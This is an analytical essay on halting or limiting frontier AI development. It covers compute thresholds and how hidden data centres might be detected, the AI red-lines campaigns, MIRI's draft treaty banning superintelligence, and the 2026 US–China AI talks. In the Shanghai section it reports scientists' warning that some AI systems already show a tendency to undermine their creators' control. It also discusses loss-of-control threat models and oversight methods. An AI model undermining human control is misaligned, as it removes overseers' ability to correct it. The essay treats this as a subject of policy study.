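*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deals with more than training limits. The Initiative says it covers five families of possible agreements. Scher and Thiergart had assumed strong political will, whereas IAPS describes the Oxford report's assumptions about both technology and politics as pessimistic. The report still presents approaches it considers workable, and argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. It expects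 detailed rules for mobile AI devices, such as weapons, to face severe political difficulty. A limit on frontier training mostly avoids that difficulty because the chips stay in buildings.

The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems because some of the same people worked on them. Scher and Miles Brundage, who also worked on the six layers, were both among the Oxford report's 27 authors.

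### How visible is a large run?

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, gives an idea of what outsiders could see. Assume a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 manages at 40% of its rated speed. The run takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.

Divided by the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

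In *How to Catch a GPU*, a later study of where these designs fail, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for 5,000. At these rates of 1 to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the run needs 29 to 35 MW, roughly the demand of 30,000 American homes.

Outsiders would probably notice a site that big if nobody tried to hide it. It needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. Electricity records would show heavy demand that hardly changes between day and night, a pattern also typical of cryptocurrency mines and some factories. Sales records might show who had bought 29,000 chips, though that is only about 0.14% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips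 in Epoch AI's count.

Satellites couldn't show what a data centre was being used for. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. Even a site full of AI chips might only be serving customers. Satellites might help inspectors decide where to go, but the inspectors would still need the methods above once they arrived.

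Visibility depends heavily on where governments set the limit. The ceilings in four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. With the same chips and the same 100 days, the requirements are:

| Size of run | Chips | Power | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290–350 MW | A very large industrial site |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29–35 MW | Distinctive cooling equipment |
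| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 3–3.5 MW | Little to distinguish it from other commercial buildings |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | about 0.3 MW | Almost nothing from outside |

These figures assume a single site. Developers can already spread training over several data centres, as Google did for its Gemini models. If the 29,000 chips were split across six sites, each site would need only about 5 or 6 MW. Scher and Thiergart expect a government set on cheating to accept the extra cost of splitting up training, which helps explain why they prefer to track chips.

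### A limit that decays

As methods improve, a limit fixed in FLOP also weakens. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years what once took C₀ takes

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ.

Scher and Thiergart put g at about 3, citing an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024). After one threefold gain, the model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes 3.3 × 10²⁵. That is about 960,000 chip-days, or 9,600 chips running for 100 days and using 10 to 12 MW. After a second gain, it takes about 3,200 chips for the same 100 days and less than 4 MW.

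A law that applied at 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering this model after the first gain in training efficiency. A developer could also train just below the limit and get a model that would have taken nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Regulators could lower the threshold by a factor of three each year, but they would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

More efficient chips make those sites even harder to find. According to Scher and Thiergart, the computation a chip does per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. Together with a threefold gain from better methods, that would cut the electricity needed for the same result almost fivefold. Within a year, the 29 to 35 MW site would need only 6 to 7 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier was reliable.

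How long a limit stays useful depends on the rate of progress, which nobody can measure very precisely. If the compute needed only halves each year, the 29,000-chip run falls below 10,000 chips after about 18 months. If it falls threefold each year, this takes about a year, and if tenfold, less than six months. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems may take over the research behind this progress relatively early, which would speed it up.

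The drop in the computing power needed to build a given capability matters less if governments want only to control the pace of the most advanced AI development. Better methods also help companies with many chips, so the largest computing clusters may still produce the most capable models, and governments might be able to monitor only the biggest developers. A halt meant to keep anyone from building a particular dangerous capability would have to cover smaller developers too, because that capability stays just as dangerous even when it takes less computing power to build.

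### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the methods in eight proposals into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. The proposals concentrated on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls, because it is the only task that involves looking for chips nobody has declared.

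Purchase records are a good start. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of those as well, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but a million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs like the one above. Investigators who know who owns a chip may also not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres includes only large sites and covers just 15% of the chips.

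Data centres get harder to recognise as they get smaller. A site with about 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions. Clymer's classifier missed all four data centres below 10 MW in its sample. Four is very few, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip detection level relies on this single study. Intelligence agencies may have an undisclosed ability to find much smaller sites.

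A state that hid its chips would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. Scher and Thiergart, who assume throughout that the state is cheating, suggest that searches might be effective for data centres with more than 50,000 chips. Neither pair gives a probability of finding a hidden site, and Shavit's 90% applies only to chips already in the directory. Governments therefore have no published figure for the chance of detecting a rival's hidden chips, which is the most worrying case.

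Some searches also need the suspected country's help. Satellites can observe it without permission, but aircraft need permission to enter its airspace, and investigators need its power companies to share their records. A treaty could require some of that help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that countries promise not to interfere with each other's observation, as in the START nuclear treaties. It also recommends infrared images, which can show the heat from chips, and customs data on important components. Baker would watch purchases of data-centre equipment and inspect warehouses where owners say their chips are only in storage. He would also look for extra chips inside declared data centres, where another busy room might attract little attention.

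People may notice violations that instruments miss. Scher and Thiergart recommend offering whistleblowers asylum and reporting channels that their own government can't easily monitor, and interviewing staff on neutral ground. A leak is more likely when more people know about a project. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20. The 1% is again invented, and people in a frightened organisation don't decide independently. Small sites employ fewer people and use less power, so this method, like the others, is less likely to detect them.

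Detection may also come too late. Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme 14 years after the treaty it violated came into force, and a hidden training run may take only 100 days. Intelligence agencies might later see signs of the finished model in a country's economy or armed forces, but Scher and Thiergart think the model would be harder to detect if the government used it only for AI research or cyber operations.

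If governments could follow every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, at the start of the agreement. Shavit expected old, untracked chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. A developer using the old chips would fall behind those with newer ones, but better methods would still let the hidden chips do more each year. If methods became three times as efficient annually, 3,200 chips missed on the first day could, after two years, do work that would have required about 29,000 at the start.

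## Red lines and draft bans, 2025–2026

While researchers worked out how to verify a halt, the American government was losing interest in agreeing to one. At the third AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which did not require anyone to stop anything. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government objected that the text was vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

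The administration then renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July Trump published a low-regulation strategy for American dominance in AI. Days later Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that the world urgently needed to agree on how to balance AI development against security, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports. The Carnegie Endowment warned against reading too much into such signals, arguing that Beijing's immediate priority was economic growth and that its motivation to address catastrophic risks might be limited.

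### Shanghai and London

The scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines met again in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, just before Li's speech. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) lists the three demands in their "Shanghai Consensus": safety assurance from frontier developers, verifiable global red lines on how AI behaves, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement. The scientists also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

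This statement warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had mostly described future dangers. The warning made the Beijing red line against deception more urgent.

The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Fu Ying, who had helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. Employees of Anthropic, the Chinese developer Stepfun and a state-affiliated Chinese think tank also signed. While in China, Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a Politburo member. The official summaries don't list which dangers they discussed. The scientists had access to senior officials, but no public commitment followed.

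The group next met in London in 2026 and addressed a narrower problem. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The scientists asked states to treat the spread of such capabilities, and of help with biological weapons, as a common threat, which was closer to what officials in Washington already wanted.

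### A deadline at the end of 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the call at the United Nations in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign.

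The Global Call for AI Red Lines launched with more than 200 prominent signatories and had more than 300 by July 2026, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, signed it. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, which none of the leading American laboratories did. The organisers had decided not to centre the text on extinction because that would have put off most of the former leaders and many organisations.

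They also avoided endorsing any particular red line. Some of their examples would ban uses of AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons or impersonate a human. Others would ban developing certain systems, such as any AI that people can't immediately shut down once they lose control of it. Leaving the choice to diplomats and scientists made the Call easier to sign, because a former president and a laboratory's chief scientist could both sign while disagreeing about where the lines should go.

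The campaign suggested that governments endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, refine them at a UN meeting in Geneva in July, and by December either start work on a General Assembly resolution or open treaty negotiations among willing states. By mid-2026 the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also said that the same six areas of danger, including loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, had come up independently at every workshop. They could not name a government that had committed itself to a red line as a result of the campaign. Their list of leaders who had voiced support for binding guardrails since the launch wrongly includes Pope Francis, who died five months before the launch.

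By early December 2026 governments had announced no such agreement. The closest the two leading powers came that year was a dialogue set up in September, which commits neither to a red line. Governments also had other priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation that drew more than 1,500 submissions before one of the 2026 meetings. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments alone chose capacity-building, which in UN talks usually means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI.

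### A prohibition and its supporters

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

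Unlike the pause letter, the new statement set two conditions instead of a length of time. It did not explain who would judge whether the conditions had been met or how anyone would enforce the prohibition.

The campaign group ControlAI sought meetings with individual legislators. Its staff explained why many researchers fear AI could cause human extinction, and asked them to publicly support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. One of its advisers wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 British legislators since late 2024, including members of the devolved parliaments. By December 2025 more than 100 had backed the campaign, among them Des Browne, a former defence secretary.

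Endorsing the statement does not commit the legislators to a particular bill, and some of them sit in the House of Lords or the devolved parliaments. In 2024 the British government promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them by the end of 2025. The briefings may have made it easier for politicians to raise the subject, but they have not yet led to a law.

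### Fifteen articles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its draft agreement in November 2025, a month after the Statement on Superintelligence, to show what such a prohibition could look like. Scher and colleagues wrote fifteen articles, with notes explaining their reasoning and citing precedents in older treaties.

Article I of the draft forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so anyone who trains AI above the draft's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would similarly have treated any national enrichment plant as a breach.

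Article III would make the United States and China the only initial members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. The technical body's director-general could change a training limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, but its status makes it hard to include as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

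Article IV sets the training limits. The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep unmonitored, would take to reach each limit if they ran at half their rated 8-bit speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to about a week |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Up to two years |
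| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than 73 days |

The separate limit on existing models exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. Nobody can recall those models, but governments could try to stop people from improving them much. This limit looks weaker than the others. Training a banned new model on an unmonitored cluster would take two years, which Scher and colleagues think is long enough to make it impractical, but the same cluster could break the limit on further training in about ten weeks.

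A developer in the middle range would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and use only methods on an approved list. A laboratory in the United States or China would therefore need permission from the other country's government. The technical body could pause the training run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exemptions, even above the ban threshold, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

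Articles V to VII cover chips. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Owners would keep their chips but would need permission to move them, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The deadline looks unrealistic even by the estimates in an appendix to the draft, under which authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

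Chip factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would stay at declared data centres, using methods like those researchers proposed in 2023–2025, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors couldn't verify. Military and other sensitive sites might admit foreign inspectors less freely and rely more on automated checks. Governments would probably insist on that, even though rivals would most want to inspect these sites.

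Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models, on training outside monitored sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to monitor. No one could teach, publish or fund prohibited work. Article IX would require each country to have an agency to enforce the rules, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six well-known models and estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, although perhaps only a few thousand do the crucial research on chips.

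Article X allows a party to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block any inspection of their own territory. The article is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council members vote to stop it. Governments could still monitor each other with their own spies and satellites.

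Articles XI and XII deal with suspected violators. An accused country would have five days to explain itself. If that didn't settle the matter, the council could require more monitoring, call for sanctions or make the country give up chips. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. The attacking party would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would agree not to retaliate.

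Article XIII would let the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits need changing. Under Article XIV, all parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the Executive Council could amend it.

### Getting in and getting out

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch six stages as one possible path, not a recommendation. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, their officials would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and warn each other before large training runs. The third stage would be for negotiating the limits and testing ways to check them, and the full agreement would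 take effect only in the fourth. The fifth would be for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth for building it.

The agreement has no end date. The proposal suggests some conditions for lifting the ban: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. These conditions go further than the two in the Statement on Superintelligence, but they also lack numerical thresholds. Because amendments need consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force even if the other thought it was safe to lift.

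A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but under Article XV it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still be a target of Protective Actions after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this would be difficult, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Enforcement against the United States or China would be even harder. The draft mentions stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters, but does not include them.

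### Objections to the ban

The limits on research would severely restrict free inquiry. A lecturer who taught a prohibited training method would break the rules, and Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They argue that if research continued, dangerous training would need less and less hardware until governments had to monitor home computers, which would be worse than limiting research. They want to restrict only work that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and to leave research on specific applications alone.

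They also cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. American export restrictions on cryptography, which they also cite, may be a closer precedent for AI because private researchers already had much of the knowledge. Those restrictions prevented wider use only until the government relaxed them in 1996.

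Article XII could start a war. The parties agree not to treat an attack on a data centre as aggression, but this does not bind a country that never signed, which may have nuclear weapons or an ally that does. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and extends it to pre-emptive strikes on computers. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider force anyway once they understood the danger, so writing the rules down strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. They cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. If the violator were China or the United States, a "measured" strike would be an attack by one nuclear power on another.

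Critics of a ban can also argue that the world would lose some of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues accept this, though existing models could keep running and developers could still build specialised ones. Their main answer is that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI that can outperform humans at every task, while the rest put it lower.

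The argument also depends on how much danger would remain under a ban. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10% without the agreement and 6% with it, because some projects stay hidden. Removing four percentage points of risk might still justify the ban, but the case is weaker than if the ban removed all ten. Scher and colleagues give no figure for the remaining risk and say it's hard to predict how well enforcement would work. They also don't know how long a halt would have to last. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that other problems, such as mass unemployment, would take years to deal with even if alignment proved easy.

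Some people also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors concede that officials could abuse it, but think continuing the race is more dangerous because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison assumes someone could control a superintelligence, which MIRI doubts.

The hardest objection to answer is that the leading country has little reason to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up America's lead. They reply that the lead is worth nothing if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it, and that leaders who understood this would want to stop. This may be right, but the agreement depends on persuading those leaders.

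MIRI has looked for signs that China could be persuaded to agree to a halt, and its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". His statement supports having the ability to stop AI development, which falls well short of agreeing to stop while China is behind.

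The draft does offer China a more concrete benefit, access to AI chips. Sales between parties would be presumed approved, so China could buy Nvidia's best chips if it accepted inspectors and did not use the chips to train large models. Sales of chipmaking equipment would still need the consent of both governments. Washington would be trading chips for restraint, which it did not do when it allowed H200 sales.

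## Official talks resume, January–July 2026

When 2026 began, American and Chinese officials had not formally discussed the risks of AI for 20 months. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called at Davos in January for the talks to resume. In February Fu Ying, who had helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. The Trump administration showed little interest until April, when an American company announced a model that alarmed officials in both countries.

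### What Mythos changed

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports that Mythos found nearly 300 in Firefox, where an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Mythos could also combine several flaws into a working attack without an expert's help at each step. Anthropic let selected organisations, none of them Chinese, use Mythos to repair their software, and it refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

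Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. He said the team had been uninterested, but that this had changed "in the past few weeks". Consistent with that timing, a US Treasury official said on 24 April, 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing.

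Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese models might match Mythos within six to twelve months. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* explains why this gave Washington a reason to talk. If the United States restricted access to such models and China did not, terrorists and criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese model. If American companies had to wait for safety reviews before releasing models, Chinese companies without that delay would catch up faster.

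China also had an immediate reason to talk, since its banks and software companies could not use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. According to The Business Times' *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*, China proposed a formal dialogue before the summit, led by Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, though neither man's ministry specialises in AI.

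Bessent said there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, Lawder reported for Reuters. Some Chinese observers gave almost the opposite explanation of America's interest, telling Geopolitechs that the United States seeks negotiations when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

### Six days in Shanghai and Beijing

Three weeks before the summit, three Americans who did not represent their government travelled to China to argue that both countries should worry about losing control of AI. Steven Kelly, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall runs the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and was the first director of AI strategy and policy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Karson Elmgren studies China at IAPS and once worked at OpenAI.

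Kelly, Beall and Elmgren describe their trip to China in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026). They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later. They spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing. They also met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives, but name none of them.

Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship. Elmgren explained how developers might govern AI systems too complex for people to supervise alone, by using several layers of monitoring, studying models' internal workings, and having other AI systems help with oversight. Kelly presented "indications and warning", an intelligence method in which analysts look for early signs of a crisis. His institute had adapted it to loss of control over AI.

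Kelly's approach may be most useful with Chinese officials who think runaway AI is a distant prospect. Two governments could watch for the same signs without first agreeing on how likely the danger is. They would still have to decide what to do if the signs appeared, and Kelly and his companions don't say whether anyone in China discussed that.

They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured dialogue, but they report no specific Chinese reply, such as an objection or an offer. They may have been inclined to hear encouragement, because they wanted the dialogue to happen and planned to continue their work at a conference in Shanghai in July.

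Geopolitechs gives a better idea of what Americans usually hear in such meetings, although it describes other unofficial talks. Chinese participants mostly raised practical matters, such as chip restrictions, model registration and copyright. Some asked why the United States expected to lead a discussion of AI safety when it had no national AI law. Others said that if Americans were so worried, they should slow their own companies down first. American participants replied that state laws and existing federal rules already covered AI, and that the worst risks could not wait until after a disaster. A few suggested that both countries build a switch into their most capable systems so that people could always shut them down.

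Some Chinese experts were particularly worried about verification, fearing that Americans would use joint tests of models to gather intelligence. Others doubted that any American commitment would survive Congress or the next election.

The April visit probably didn't put AI on the summit agenda. The Treasury announced the agenda item on the travellers' third day in China, and American newspapers got the story from officials in Washington. The visit may have helped some Chinese officials prepare, but there is no public evidence either way.

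### What the presidents agreed in May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The clearest official statement about AI came on 19 May, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that the presidents had held constructive exchanges and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The ministry's record of the briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), doesn't specify what the dialogue would cover.

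The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases. It doesn't mention AI, although Bessent counted the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements. The White House wrote the fact sheet for American workers, farmers and manufacturers, which may explain why it left AI out, but the omission left the two governments without a shared text to refer to.

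Bessent wanted the two countries to agree on best practices for keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When asked which guardrails, he said the ones people talk about all the time. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of checking the brakes before setting off. None of them proposed that either country stop or slow its AI development.

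The presidents had agreed only to talk. Bessent said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they had not begun by late July. Quartz reported that officials expected to meet before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. They had not settled the date, the place, the agenda or who would attend. China planned to spend a month deciding which ministries to send, and wanted technical discussions instead of political ones. Americans at the 2024 Geneva talks had complained that China sent diplomats to a technical meeting, so this preference, if sincere, was a promising sign.

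### Nobody in charge

Deciding whom to send was difficult because several agencies in each country shared the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test a frontier model are not the ones who can tell a company what to do. The table summarises who does what.

| Task | United States | China |
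|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by voluntary agreement with companies; the Energy Department for nuclear risks | Separate institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Assessing security threats | National Security Agency and several cyber agencies | Two security ministries and the armed forces |
| Regulating companies | Commerce Department controls exports; no agency licenses models | Internet regulator clears AI services; other ministries handle industry and planning |
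| Negotiating | Treasury, with the State Department responsible for arms control | Foreign ministry, which can't direct the ministries above |
| Reaching the top leader | Bessent | Possibly Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but little political protection. In April the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. That month Trump signed an order creating a secret process for identifying models with dangerous cyber abilities, under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

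China has no direct equivalent of CAISI, so an American agency would have no obvious counterpart there. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks, and it doesn't test models itself, though some members do.

The Asia Society suggests starting with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, because neither government wants others to have them. The Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. Although fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks brought the Americans back to the talks, cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and copying American models. The Asia Society expects at least one or two years of work, leading to technical channels and modest confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

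Bureaucracy probably explains the slow start better than it explains the lack of an agreement. Biden and Xi agreed on a joint statement about nuclear weapons without any of this machinery, though the statement didn't require inspectors. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, although it had no special authority over frontier AI. A mutual halt would demand much more, because each government would need a body that could order a company to stop and check whether it had complied.

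### Seeking limits or exchanging information

American experts disagreed about the purpose of the talks, and according to Semafor the disagreement did not follow party lines. Chris McGuire, who ran US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the talks should eventually lead to limits on AI in both countries, but not yet. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States. He thinks this is close enough for China to believe it can catch up, so it is unwilling to accept any agreement that would hold it back.

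McGuire sees three ways to change this. The United States could relax its chip controls and hope that China keeps its side of an agreement. It could wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten China into cooperating. Or it could do what he recommends and tighten the controls until its lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then be so worried about American AI that even modest limits on it would be worth negotiating for. Meanwhile, he thinks the two sides should talk only about safety, without discussing chips or expecting an agreement.

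This strategy has two weaknesses. McGuire says that any agreement with China today would be impossible to verify, but expects a future one to work because American AI would be good enough to catch violations. He doesn't explain how a better model would find a hidden data centre or work out what its chips were doing. A larger lead might make the United States less willing to limit itself. McGuire admits that China would have little leverage, so American leaders would have to want the limits for their own reasons, perhaps because they feared losing control of their systems.

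His history also gives the missile crisis too much credit. He says American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantial before 1962, but the test ban that followed the crisis depended on years of earlier work. Negotiators finished it quickly only by leaving out underground tests, which they didn't know how to inspect.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly, without negotiating, to compare how they test models and reduce risks. The first subjects would be cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on what the other did. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come up later, once there was some trust. Export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its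 model weights would be off the agenda.

They make McGuire sound keener on an early deal than he is. They quote him on "modest constraints" as though these were a goal for the dialogue, but in his article the constraints come after years of pressure. Both they and McGuire want the 2026 talks to focus narrowly on safety and leave out chips. They disagree more about whether the United States should use its lead to force a later agreement.

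Sheehan (2026) makes the most developed case for an exchange in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calling the approach "AI safety in parallel". He expects each country to take precautions because they serve its own security. Talks can improve those precautions and show each government that the other isn't ignoring the danger. American officials don't need to trust Chinese assurances, because they can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Some safety techniques would also help a rival build stronger AI, so Sheehan would share only those that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

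This could work for precautions that a government would take anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 nuclear statement, in which each president endorsed something he already believed. But few governments would halt AI development while a rival continued. Parallel safety can't solve that problem, and Sheehan concedes that his approach might be insufficient. It might still make a halt more likely if the exchanges convinced officials that winning the race was more dangerous than they had thought.

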